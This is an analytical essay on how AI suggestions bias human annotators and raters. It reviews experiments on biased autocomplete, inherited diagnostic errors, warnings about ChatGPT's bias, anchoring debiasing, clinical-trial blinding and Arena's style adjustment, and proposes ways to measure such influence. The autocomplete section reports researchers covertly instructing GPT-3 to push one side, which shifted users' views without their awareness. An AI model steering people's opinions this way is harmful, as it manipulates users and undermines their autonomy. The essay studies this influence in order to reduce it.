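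The standard used to judge the labels must also be free of the model's influence. In *An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues (2025) had six people annotate each video, three with suggestions and three without, then built a consensus from the majority view of all six. If suggestions move the three who see them in the same direction, they can move the consensus too, and the assisted labels will look more accurate when compared with it.

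Pangakis and Wolken (2025), in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, found that the quality of GPT-4's labels varied considerably between tasks, even within the same dataset, and concluded that researchers need human labels to validate them. At least some of the annotators who provide those human labels must not see the model's. Where an item has no single right answer, a second panel could compare the labels made with and without suggestions, without knowing which are which. If the panel prefers the assisted labels, the suggestions probably helped annotators notice something they had missed.

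## Warning people that an AI is biased or makes mistakes

Schroeder and colleagues told some of their annotators that an AI had suggested the labels, but not that it could be wrong. A rating project could easily add that warning, as chatbot companies do with notices such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes". Experiments published in 2026 suggest that the benefit varies widely. Warnings made no detectable difference to people writing with a biased autocomplete tool. They reduced errors in a simulated medical task, though by much less in one experiment than in another. They also removed about a quarter of ChatGPT's influence on people's economic opinions.

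### Autocomplete that takes sides

An autocomplete tool can affect what people think as well as what they write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote unaided, while others saw suggestions from GPT-3, a language model that the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side. Both the posts and participants' answers in a later survey moved towards the assigned side. The model tended to drop its assigned opinion when a participant argued strongly against it, so the researchers kept inserting hidden reminders, which probably made its bias more persistent than an ordinary writing assistant's.

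Several of the same researchers went on to test warnings. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 participants. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. People who used an autocomplete tool that favoured the tests ended up almost half a point closer to the tool's position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote unaided.

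About 30 per cent of those with the tool accepted none of its words, and their attitudes shifted too. Many of them presumably ignored the suggestions because they disagreed with them, which would make the shift in this group look smaller than it was. That a shift still appeared suggests that reading the tool's words was enough to influence some people.

Another group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing, and the list had less influence than the autocomplete tool. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that part of the tool's influence comes from leading people to put biased views into their own writing. However, the groups also differed in timing, since people with the list read all the arguments before they started, while people with the tool saw each one as they were looking for something to say.

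Roughly three-quarters of participants with the tool called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Dolan reports that most disagreed that it had influenced their thinking or arguments.

A minority of participants who shifted a lot could account for the average shift, so it doesn't prove that most of these denials were wrong. A better test would compare the deniers with people who wrote unaided, as Wilson and colleagues did with anchors in 1996.

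### Warnings before and after writing

In the second experiment, 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had measured their opinions weeks earlier. People who used the tool moved towards the AI's position, but those who wrote unaided did not. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they started and told others about it immediately after they finished. Neither approach reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that this surprised the team, because similar warnings have had some success against misinformation.

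Accounts of the warnings differ slightly. In Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, the senior researcher, Mor Naaman, says the team told people to be careful because the AI was going to be, or had been, biased. Science News compares the warning to the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. These are different messages, since an assistant can be one-sided without making a factual mistake. Neither account mentions whether participants learned which side the tool favoured, which they would need to know to correct for its bias.

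The abstract and the news reports also give no margin of error for the warnings' effect, so the warnings may have done nothing or helped a little. If the researchers divided the 1,097 people evenly into four groups (no tool, tool without a warning, warning before, warning after) and attitudes had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the 95 per cent margin of error for the difference between two groups would be about 0.2 points. If the tool moved attitudes by 0.45 points, the researchers would easily have detected the effect of a warning that removed the whole shift, but could have missed the effect of one that removed a third of it. Adjusting for each person's earlier opinion would narrow the margin somewhat. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the warnings did not remove all of the influence than that they had no effect.

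### A medical AI with one systematic error

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports more encouraging results from a task that has right answers. Participants played doctors diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of tissue samples. The diagnosis depended on whether a sample had more dark cells or more light cells. Everyone had to pass a practice test first.

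Participants then classified 60 samples, each with a label from a supposed AI above it. The AI labelled 50 correctly and 10 incorrectly. Those 10 all had the same proportion of dark cells, which was 40 per cent in the first experiment and 60 per cent in the other two. The researchers then told participants that the AI was switched off and had them classify 25 more samples without it. If participants still made the same error, they had adopted the AI's bias.

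In Experiment 1, some of the 175 students read that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and others read that 80 per cent were correct. Experiments 2 and 3, with 198 and 243 participants, used a more general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample that the AI always got wrong. The figures for Experiment 2 are averages of the two versions of the task.

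| Experiment | What people read | Errors with AI on | Errors with AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, but never saw the AI's labels | 4% | 6% |

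Vicente and Matute conclude from Experiment 1 that emphasising the AI's errors works better than emphasising its accuracy, but the evidence for this is thin. Students who read about the 20 per cent error rate made significantly fewer errors than those who read nothing about accuracy, but only in the second half of the AI phase. They never differed significantly from students who read that the AI was correct 80 per cent of the time (P = 0.997 in the second half). Vicente and Matute describe an earlier study by Kim and Song in which people were less likely to accept an AI's recommendations after reading about its performance, whether the researchers presented it as 80 per cent accuracy or a 20 per cent error rate.

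The general warning helped more clearly in Experiment 2, where warned participants made significantly fewer errors overall (P = 0.005). Experiment 3 repeated the test and added a group that never saw the AI's labels. While the AI was on, the warning made hardly any difference. Warned and unwarned participants both followed about a third of the wrong labels, whereas participants without the AI rarely made those errors.

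### How much influence the warnings left

Experiment 3 is the only one of the three with a group that can serve as a control, so it allows a direct estimate of the residual share:

with AI on: (32 − 4) / (35 − 4) = 0.90

with AI off: (15 − 6) / (24 − 6) = 0.50

Both estimates are rough. The published standard deviations imply 95 per cent intervals of about 0.6 to 1.4 for the first share and 0.1 to 1.0 for the second. The control group had also read the warning, so its low error rate could partly reflect extra caution. This probably matters little, because Vicente and Matute had previously found error rates of 0 to 6 per cent among people doing similar tasks alone.

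Some of the AI's influence probably remained after the AI was off, even though the warning may have halved it. Vicente and Matute found that warned participants no longer differed significantly at that point from people who had never used the AI, and they take this as a sign that the warning protected people from taking over its bias. But their test adjusted strictly for the number of comparisons. Without that adjustment, the 9-point gap between the two groups has an interval of roughly 2 to 16 points.

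With the AI on, the general warning reduced errors by about 12 percentage points in Experiment 2 and 3 points in Experiment 3, but these estimates are so imprecise that chance could explain the difference. If the control group's 4 per cent error rate also applies to Experiment 2, the share of the AI's influence that remained after the warning was about 0.5 in that experiment. Pooling the two experiments gives a share of about 0.7.

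Experiment 1 has no good baseline. If students working alone would have misclassified between 0 and 6 per cent of the samples that were 40 per cent dark, the statement about a 20 per cent error rate left a residual share between 0.30 and 0.45. But in Experiment 3, people without the AI misclassified 13 per cent of those samples. If the students in Experiment 1 found them equally hard, the statement removed the AI's influence completely.

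The same figure shows that the AI's labels could help as well as mislead. In Experiment 3, where the AI was right about the samples that were 40 per cent dark, people who saw its labels got only 3 to 5 per cent of them wrong. But people with the AI still made more errors overall, about four each across all 60 samples with or without the warning, compared with about two for people without the AI.

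Warnings can also make people reject good advice, but there was little sign of that here. In Experiment 3, warned participants misclassified 5 per cent of the samples that were 40 per cent dark, compared with 3 per cent for unwarned participants. This mistake was easy to avoid in the task because anyone who distrusted a label could look at the cells.

### Telling people that ChatGPT opposes their party

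In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) again tested warnings about opinions, this time with an AI that openly tried to persuade people. They recruited 2,144 Americans who believed at least one of six claims that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing. They instructed ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view without making up evidence, and each participant had a three-round conversation with it.

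Before the conversation, the control group saw only a waiting screen. A second group read a general notice that AI systems can be biased despite efforts to make them balanced, and that people should not treat them as a final authority. The other two groups read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. One of these groups also read facts about the politics of Sam Altman, the head of the company that makes ChatGPT, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party. The researchers chose real donations, statements and photographs, and showed Democrats a Republican set and Republicans a Democratic set.

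On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken claim fell by 1.20 points in the control group, 0.93 points in the group given the shorter partisan warning, and 0.86 points in the group given the longer one. DiGiuseppe and Robison estimate that the shorter warning reduced persuasion by 23 per cent (95 per cent interval 9 to 35) and the longer one by 28 per cent (16 to 40), leaving 77 and 72 per cent of the persuasive effect.

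These shares are based on the assumption that nobody's opinion would have changed without the conversation. But the researchers selected people who had just agreed with the claim, and some of them would probably have agreed less strongly if asked again. If this accounts for 0.2 points of the fall in each group, the residual share after the longer warning is (0.86 − 0.2) / (1.20 − 0.2), or 0.66, so most of ChatGPT's influence still remains.

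Some participants may also have paid little attention to the warning. Afterwards, 76 to 80 per cent correctly said whether they had read about a bias and, if so, which one. A warning that everyone remembered might have reduced persuasion a little more.

Both partisan warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than the general notice did. This is useful evidence about wording because the researchers randomly assigned the messages within a single task. The general notice is much closer to the disclaimers that chatbots already carry.

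People who saw the partisan warnings stayed interested in the conversation. Those who saw the longer one wrote and argued more than the control group, according to an automated comparison of 2,010 transcripts. Among people who had strongly believed the mistaken claim, 22.1 per cent changed sides completely after the longer warning, compared with 34.4 per cent of the control group.

The warning made people more resistant to the AI, which is a success if that was its purpose. But the AI was arguing for the view that most economists hold, and if they are right, the warning left people with less accurate opinions.

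### What people said about the AI's influence

Some of these experiments also show whether people could tell how much an AI had influenced them. After the diagnosis task, participants rated from 1 to 9 how far they had followed the AI's recommendations. Those who reported following it more had made more of its characteristic errors, with correlations of 0.58, 0.49 and 0.55 in the three experiments. Their ratings were therefore informative about the AI's influence, though participants could have based them on how often they remembered agreeing with it.

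Noticing that the AI made mistakes offered limited protection against its influence. In Experiment 3, over 80 per cent of participants in both AI groups said they had detected errors. These participants estimated the error rate at about 20 per cent on average, close to the true figure of 17 per cent. In Experiment 1, the students who read nothing about accuracy gave the most accurate estimate of the three groups, 22 per cent, yet they followed the wrong labels most often.

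In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot tested accurate, biased and noisy algorithms and found that people underrated the biased algorithm's influence compared with the accurate one's. The 120 participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going from left to right. The biased algorithm's answers were about 25 points too high, while the noisy algorithm's errors were equally large but went in both directions. Participants always gave their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's answer, so any change in their estimates came from what they had learned in earlier rounds, not from copying.

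The biased algorithm increased people's average overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 percentage points. The accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants reported about as much influence from the noisy algorithm as from the biased one (P = 0.11), although the noisy algorithm had no detectable effect on either bias or accuracy.

People may have judged influence by how close the algorithm's answers were to their own, as some participants in the pain-rating experiment seem to have done. The accurate algorithm's answers would usually have been closest, and the other two algorithms' answers would have been about equally far away. If so, people would fail to report being consistently influenced by a source they often disagreed with.

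But the small size of the effect makes the denials look less serious. Glickman and Sharot write that participants were unaware of the biased algorithm's strong effect, but it moved their estimates by only 2 points on a 100-point scale, about 8 per cent of the algorithm's own bias. A participant who said that it had influenced her only slightly would have been right. In a follow-up, 50 people worked for longer with only the biased algorithm, and the induced bias reached 5 points. The researchers did not test a warning, but they suggested testing one.

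DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants rated how persuasive ChatGPT had been. Those who had read the longer partisan warning rated ChatGPT less persuasive than the control group did, and it had in fact persuaded them less. They may have recognized that it influenced them less, but they may also have been reluctant to admit being persuaded by a chatbot after reading that it was biased against their party.

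### Possible reasons for the different results

The table compares the estimates. For comparison, the three correct warnings about an anchor in the 1996 experiments left residual shares of 0.51 to 0.61.

| Task | Warning | Residual share |
|---|---|---|
| Writing with biased autocomplete | The AI is biased | Unknown, but no detectable reduction |
| Diagnosis, Experiment 2, AI on | AI can be biased and make mistakes | About 0.5, with a borrowed baseline |
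| Diagnosis, Experiment 3, AI on | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 0.90 |
| Diagnosis, Experiment 3, AI off | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 0.50 |
| Economics, conversation with ChatGPT | ChatGPT leans towards the other party | 0.77 |
| Economics, conversation with ChatGPT | The same, with details about Altman | 0.72 |

None of these experiments gave the same warning in different kinds of task, so the explanations that follow are hypotheses.

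A warning may work better when people can check the AI's answer. Someone who doubts a diagnosis can look at the cells again, but can't check on the screen whether the death penalty should be illegal. The diagnosis experiments included a small test of this idea. After the AI was off, participants also classified samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no right answer. In Experiment 2, warned participants classified 59 per cent of these in the direction of the AI's bias, compared with 66 per cent for unwarned participants. The difference was not significant, and its interval runs from about 18 points fewer to 4 points more. This is consistent with warnings helping less in ambiguous cases, but doesn't establish it.

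Being able to check an AI's output is not enough to make a warning work, and it may not be necessary. The samples in Experiment 3 were as easy to check as those in Experiment 2, but the warning hardly helped while the AI was on. ChatGPT's economic arguments were much harder to check in a short conversation, yet warnings of partisan bias made them less persuasive.

A stated error rate might help people decide how much to distrust the AI, but in the diagnosis task it didn't show them which labels were wrong. Someone who rejects one label in five at random will mostly reject correct ones, so the figure was useful only if it made people look more carefully at every sample. The general warning in Experiment 2 also reduced errors without giving a figure, and no experiment here directly compared the two kinds of warning.

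The warnings about autocomplete might have failed more because people were writing. Williams-Ceci mentions three possible mechanisms. People may adjust their attitudes to agree with what they have written, they may infer their attitudes from it, or the arguments they have written may come to mind more easily. In each case the new opinion comes directly from their own essay. A warning about the AI gives them little reason to distrust that essay, especially if they believe they used only the suggestions they already agreed with.

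This explanation has to account for the people who accepted none of the suggested words but shifted anyway. They may have expressed the AI's ideas in their own words. Participants in the economics experiment also wrote, but they were replying to ChatGPT, and after the longer warning they argued with it. Writing might therefore make people more open to an AI's influence when they continue its sentences, and less open when they reply to it.

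Unlike a general disclaimer, the partisan warnings also gave participants the supposed direction of ChatGPT's bias and a reason to resist it, since the bias was against their own side. Knowing the direction of a bias and being motivated to correct it are two of the conditions that Wilson and Brekke thought necessary for correction. The experiment can't separate their effects, because every partisan warning supplied both.

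People's trust in AI may also outweigh a mild warning. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, participants judged whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad on average, then saw a second answer and could change their own. When the answer differed from theirs, they switched 33 per cent of the time if they knew it came from an AI, but only 17 per cent of the time if the researchers had told them that the AI's answers came from a person. A notice that reads "AI can make mistakes" may therefore raise the AI's influence as well as lower it, because it also tells people that the answer comes from an AI.

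Trust can also grow during the task. To avoid a bad first impression, Vicente and Matute made sure that the AI's first ten answers were correct for every participant. In Experiment 3, both AI groups made more errors in the second half of the AI phase than in the first. A warning that people read once, before a long run of good advice, may have little effect by the time they need it. Vicente and Matute cite a study by Vered and colleagues in which warned participants still followed incorrect advice, though those with a negative first impression of the AI were more reluctant to do so.

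### Which task is closest to rating AI output

Checking suggested labels is most like the diagnosis task. In both, a person goes through many items, sees the AI's answer beside each one and decides whether to accept it. A general warning might therefore reduce the influence of suggested labels, but Experiment 3 gives little reason to expect it to remove most of that influence while the suggestions are still on the screen.

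Real labelling is usually harder than comparing two colours. In Experiment 3, people working alone misclassified only 4 per cent of the samples on which the AI misled others, so a participant who doubted the AI could easily find the right answer. A rater who doubts a suggested label such as "Mistrust or Skepticism" may reread the text and still not know whether the label is right. When a rater scores the quality of an answer from 0 to 100, there may be no exact right score, so the samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells are a better comparison for that task.

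The participants who talked to ChatGPT are a closer match for someone who reads a chatbot's case for or against rent control and rates how convincing it is. But raters usually score a finished answer and can't argue back. If participants resisted by arguing, the partisan warnings might work less well on raters.

The autocomplete experiments are least like giving a score, but they resemble other work that raters do on some projects, such as writing free-text feedback or example answers that developers can use in training. A rater who writes these with an AI assistant could adopt its opinions in the same way, and the evidence so far gives no reason to think that a warning would prevent it.

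In all these experiments the AI gave advice or tried to persuade, whereas raters often have to judge the AI itself. A warning that a chatbot is biased could then directly affect the ratings. Vicente and Matute describe a study by Gaba and colleagues in which people were less likely to trust a fair model when it came with an explicit warning about bias. Warning raters about only one of two chatbots might lead them to give it lower scores, whether or not it deserved them. Giving the same warning about both would avoid favouring either, but it could still make raters stricter with every answer.

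## Procedures that do more than tell raters to ignore a cue

Raters who are warned about a cue still have to guess how much it has influenced them. A project can instead ask them to think of reasons against the cue, collect their judgements before they see it, hide it from them, or adjust the scores afterwards. The evidence for these procedures comes from very different tasks, so their effect sizes are only roughly comparable.

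### Thinking of reasons against the cue

Chapman and Johnson proposed that an anchor makes people think of whatever fits it. If so, asking people what doesn't fit should weaken its effect. In the spring of 1993, they asked students how likely it was that American troops would be fighting in the former Yugoslavia within a year. Each student first said whether the chance was above or below a given number, either 30 or 70 per cent. Some then wrote down a reason supporting that number, some wrote a reason against it, and others wrote nothing.

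Among students who wrote nothing, those who had seen 70 per cent gave estimates 24.0 points higher than those who had seen 30 per cent. The gap was 6.2 points among students who wrote a reason against the number. Among those who wrote a reason supporting it, the gap was 17.3 points, which was not significantly different from 24.0, perhaps because people were already thinking of such reasons.

In a later experiment, students estimated how likely a Republican was to win the 1996 presidential election, with the last two digits of their Social Security numbers as the anchor. Each extra point on the anchor raised estimates by 0.31 points among students who gave no reason, and by 0.11 points among those who gave a reason against the anchor.

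A smaller experiment, with 24 students, suggests that the procedure works by changing what people examine. Students set a rent for an apartment after comparing it with a much better or much worse one, while a computer recorded how long they looked at each feature. Those who answered a neutral question looked at the apartment's best feature for longer when the comparison was with a good apartment (1.61 seconds, against 1.32 with a bad one). Those who had to find the biggest difference looked at it for longer when the comparison was with a bad apartment (2.05 seconds, against 1.32 with a good one).

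Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tested the procedure on experts. An experimenter took a ten-year-old Opel Kadett to 60 mechanics and car dealers. He told each of them he thought it should sell for either about 2,800 or about 5,000 German Marks, and asked whether that was too high or too low. He also told half of them that a friend thought the 5,000 was too high or the 2,800 too low, and asked what argued against the figure he had named.

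Experts who gave no arguments valued the car at 3,563 Marks after the high figure and 2,520 after the low one, a gap of 1,043. Those who gave arguments valued it at 3,130 and 2,783, a gap of 347. With 15 experts in each group, the reduction of 696 Marks has a 95 per cent interval of about 20 to 1,370. The friend's remark may also explain some of the reduction, because it gave the experts a second opinion against the anchor.

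The largest of these experiments had the weakest result. In Wong (2024), *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, 406 people with experience of assessing suppliers rated an invented company from 1 to 9 on cost, quality, service and delivery. They first saw the company's ratings from the previous year, which included either an 8 or a 2 for cost. Some had to give two reasons why that old cost score was too high or too low.

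None of these experiments had a group without an anchor, so the last column of the table gives the share of the gap between high and low anchors that remained.

| What people judged | Gap with no reasons | Gap after reasons against the anchor | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of troops going to Yugoslavia | 24.0 points | 6.2 points | 0.26 |
| Chance of a Republican president | 0.31 per point of anchor | 0.11 per point of anchor | 0.35 |
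| Value of a used car | 1,043 Marks | 347 Marks | 0.33 |
| Supplier's cost rating | 1.63 points | 0.99 points | 0.61 |
| Chance of using the supplier again | 13.4 points | 2.3 points | 0.17 |

Wong concludes that giving reasons works against high anchors but not low ones, but the experiment doesn't show that it works better against one than the other. On cost, giving reasons lowered the average rating by 0.46 points after the high score and raised it by 0.18 after the low one. Only the first change was significant, on a one-sided test. The two changes differ by 0.28 points, with a margin of error of about 0.67 either way.

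Another group in the same experiment pictured the best and worst possible suppliers before seeing the old score. Wong reports that this worked only against low anchors. However, all ten of this group's averages were higher than those of the group with no procedure, after both high and low anchors, so picturing the extremes may simply have made people more generous.

### When the reasons outweigh the anchor

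Giving reasons for or against an outcome may shift a judgement in the direction of those reasons without removing the anchor's influence. In a second experiment, Mussweiler and colleagues asked 31 students to compare the chance of each of two political events with either 20 or 80 per cent, and then to estimate it. Whichever number they had seen, some students listed three arguments that an event would happen and others listed three that it would not. The arguments moved the estimates, but the gap between estimates made with the low and high anchors did not shrink significantly.

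Without arguments, estimates were 0.76 standard deviations higher after an anchor of 80 per cent than after one of 20. Students who argued against the high anchor averaged −0.26 and those who argued against the low one averaged 0.12, which reversed the order. With 10 or 11 students in each group, the reversal could be chance, but three strong arguments could plausibly outweigh a weak anchor. Mussweiler and colleagues add that the procedure can distort an accurate judgement if the suspected influence isn't there.

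Someone also has to decide whether to ask raters why a score is too high or why it is too low. The researchers made that choice in all these experiments, and they knew which anchors were high. The managers of a rating project usually don't know whether a suggested score of 75 is too high. If they ask a rater why it is too high, they are telling her that it is. They could ask for one reason it might be too high and one reason it might be too low, but these experiments did not test that.

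Some raters won't write any reasons. Chapman and Johnson dropped 13 of the 172 students in the Yugoslavia experiment because they did not write the required reason. Raters paid for each answer they score have more incentive to skip the step or type the same reason every time.

### Judging before seeing the cue

Raters who have already committed to a label might resist a wrong suggestion more easily. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested a version of this idea with an earlier form of their diagnosis task, in which a supposed AI always mislabelled one kind of tissue sample. In the third experiment, 197 people classified 40 samples alone and 40 with the AI's labels. The researchers randomized which set came first, and expected working alone first to protect people from the AI's errors.

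| Order | Errors on the AI's problem samples, first 40 | Errors on the AI's problem samples, next 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, then with the AI | 7% | 37% |
| With the AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |

People who had just classified these samples almost perfectly still followed the AI's wrong labels as often as people who had used the AI from the start. The difference between the two groups has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so the practice might have helped a little, but it can't have prevented most of the errors. Most people knew the AI could be wrong, since 81 per cent said they had noticed mistakes.

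A rating project would probably record the rater's own label for each item before showing her the AI's suggestion. The experiment did not test this procedure. People had practised the task alone, but the samples in the second set were new, so they saw the AI's label for each one without first committing to their own answer.

A label that a rater records before seeing the AI's suggestion is useful even if she later changes her mind, because the suggestion for that item cannot have affected it, though suggestions for earlier items may have. In the 2026 experiments, people who started with the AI kept making its errors after it was turned off. A rater's initial label for item 500 may therefore reflect what she picked up from the previous 499 suggestions. To get labels free of the model's influence, a project needs some raters who have never seen its suggestions.

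The first judgement can also become an anchor. Suppose a rater scores an answer 60, and then a suggestion of 80 draws her attention to a correct calculation she had overlooked. She would have given 80 if she had noticed it at the start, but now she only moves up to 68. Her final score depends less on the suggestion but is also less accurate. The managers should use the 60 if they want to measure how well the model agrees with people. If they want the best score for the answer, they might do better to ask another person who sees both numbers unlabelled, though that person would have two anchors.

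### Hiding the cue

Medical researchers have studied what happens when the people who judge results know something they shouldn't use. In a clinical trial, an assessor rating patients' improvement may see more of it in those she knows received the new treatment. Blinding means keeping that knowledge from her.

*Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2013) combined 16 trials in which a blinded and an unblinded assessor had judged the same outcome on a subjective rating scale. This design measures the effect of blinding better than comparing blinded trials with unblinded ones, because those trials also differ in their patients, treatments and general quality. Across the 2,854 patients, unblinded assessors rated treatments as more beneficial by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent interval 0.06 to 0.40).

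In relative terms, that exaggerated the treatments' effect by 68 per cent. Together the two figures imply an average effect of about 0.34 standard deviations when assessors were blinded and 0.57 when they were not. Around 40 per cent of the benefit that unblinded assessors reported therefore came from knowing who had been treated. The estimate is rough, with an interval for the exaggeration of 14 to 230 per cent.

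In *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues studied outcomes with two possible values, such as "healed" or "not healed". They divided the odds ratio from unblinded assessors by the odds ratio from blinded ones. The average result for subjective outcomes was 0.64 (0.43 to 0.96), according to *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a review of such research. Suppose half the untreated patients fail to heal, and blinded assessors find that 44 per cent of treated patients fail to heal, an odds ratio of 0.80. At the average ratio, unblinded assessors would put the treated figure at about 34 per cent, an odds ratio of about 0.51. The review gives a similar ratio, 0.73, for the time until an event that someone has to judge.

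The same review found no difference (a ratio of 1.01) when it pooled four studies that mixed subjective and objective outcomes. This is consistent with the other results, because an assessor has little room for interpretation when the outcome is death, and including such outcomes dilutes the effect. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a later meta-analysis, rates the evidence that unblinded assessors exaggerate benefits as moderate certainty when blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same trial, and as low certainty when the comparison is between different trials.

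Comparisons within one trial can also mislead, because the two assessors may differ in more than what they know. For example, if the unblinded assessor is the patient's own doctor and the blinded one works from photographs, the doctor may notice real improvements that the photographs don't show. This would explain a gap in favour of treatment only if such improvements were more common in treated patients, which is possible when a treatment works.

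No assessors in these studies were told to ignore what they knew, so the studies can't show how blinding compares with such an instruction. But blinded assessors don't have the information that would bias them, so they have no bias from it to correct, however large it would have been.

Rating projects can hide suggested labels, item numbers, model names and other raters' scores, but not an answer's length or tone. Medicine has the same problem. *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* notes that blinding is harder in trials of surgery and medical devices than in drug trials. A project could strip out headings and bold type before raters see an answer, but if it shortens the answer or rewrites it in a neutral tone, raters are no longer judging what the chatbot wrote.

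Hiding a suggestion also removes any help it could have provided. This matters little when the goal is independent ratings, but more when the goal is mainly correct labels. Hiding a model's name has a drawback too, since the name may remind a rater to check for a mistake the model often makes.

### Adjusting the scores afterwards

The public leaderboard Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, uses statistics to deal with features it can't hide. Ordinarily, a leaderboard of this kind estimates a quality score for each model that best predicts which answers people vote for. In August 2024, Arena's researchers added a term for style:

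log-odds that A beats B = quality of A − quality of B + weight × style difference

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to B's. They are 0 when the models are evenly matched and positive when A is the favourite. The style difference can be the gap between the two answers' lengths divided by their total length. If A writes 600 words and B writes 200, the style difference is 400/800, or 0.5. Arena's version also counts headings, bold phrases and lists, each with its own weight.

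The calculation estimates the weights and the quality scores together from the votes. This is possible because the same model writes longer answers to some questions than to others. In an invented example, model A wins 53 per cent of votes against model B when their answers are equally long, and 65 per cent when A's answer has 600 words and B's has 200.

equal length: quality of A − quality of B = ln(53/47) = 0.12

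A longer: 0.12 + weight × 0.5 = ln(65/35) = 0.62

weight = (0.62 − 0.12) / 0.5 = 1.0

Suppose A's answer is the longer one in four-fifths of the votes. A then wins 62.6 per cent overall, but the adjusted quality scores differ by only 0.12, which corresponds to A winning 53 per cent of votes between answers of equal length.

The adjusted ranking was optional until 2025, when Arena made it the default. A model therefore gets less credit in the main ranking for votes it gains by writing longer answers than its competitors.

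The adjustment removes everything that goes with length, including real quality. Perhaps A writes 600 words when a question has an important exception, which B leaves out. Voters are then right to prefer A's answer, but the calculation still attributes A's extra 12 percentage points to style. As with the lawyers in JudgmentBench, the votes can't show how much of the preference for length is a mistake. An adjusted ranking shows roughly how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting, not how good their answers are.

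The adjustment can also remove too little. Any feature that it leaves out, such as a confident tone, still counts towards a model's quality score. The single weight for length is an average over all voters and questions, so it will be too large for a voter who dislikes long answers and too small for one who favors them without reading to the end. This matters little for a ranking based on many thousands of votes, but the method can't correct an individual vote.

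*Blinding in Clinical Trials* is more pessimistic about adjustment in medicine, arguing that no analysis can reliably correct for bias caused by a lack of blinding. The difference is partly that the assessor in an unblinded trial knows which patients were treated. She judges no treated patient without that knowledge, so there is no data from which to estimate a weight. A rating project that shows a suggested label on every item has the same problem, but can easily fix it by leaving the suggestion off some items.

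### Showing the cue at random

Suppose a project normally shows raters a suggested score beside every answer. The managers pick 1,000 answers at random and send each to two raters, and a coin toss decides which rater sees the suggestion. Because both raters score the same answer, its quality can't explain a difference between their scores, and the coin tosses balance out strict and lenient raters. If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average difference will have a margin of error of about 1.2 points.

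That average can be misleading, because suggestions that raise the scores of weak answers and lower those of strong ones could leave it unchanged. The managers can avoid this by adding 10 points to the model's score for one rater and subtracting 10 for the other. If raters who see the higher number average 73 and those who see the lower one average 67, a 20-point difference in the suggestion has moved scores by 6 points. Each point of error in a suggestion then moves the rating by about 0.3 points.

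Scores that raters gave after seeing an altered suggestion shouldn't go into the final dataset, and a few hundred altered suggestions are better than thousands because raters may learn from them. Learning also affects the simpler check, in which raters see no suggestion on some items. If they have adopted the model's habits from suggestions on other items, their scores with and without suggestions will be more alike than they should be. Comparing both sets of scores with those of a few raters who have never seen a suggestion would reveal this.

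Managers can test an instruction in the same way, by giving a random half of the raters a guideline to disregard suggestions. If the effect is 0.3 points per point without the guideline and 0.2 with it, the residual share is about 0.67. They will need more answers than for the basic check to distinguish a reduction of that size from chance, because they are comparing two estimated effects, each with its own error.

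Cues that belong to the answer take more work to vary. Delivery is easy, as on compar:IA, because the words stay the same, but tone requires a hesitant and a confident version of each answer. Length is the hardest because extra words nearly always add something, even if only repetition. A check on length therefore measures the effect of a particular way of making answers longer.

People can come to follow an AI more as they work, as they did in Vicente and Matute's diagnosis tasks, so the result of a check may not last. A project that tests its raters only in their first week could miss this change, so it should spread the test items over the whole project.
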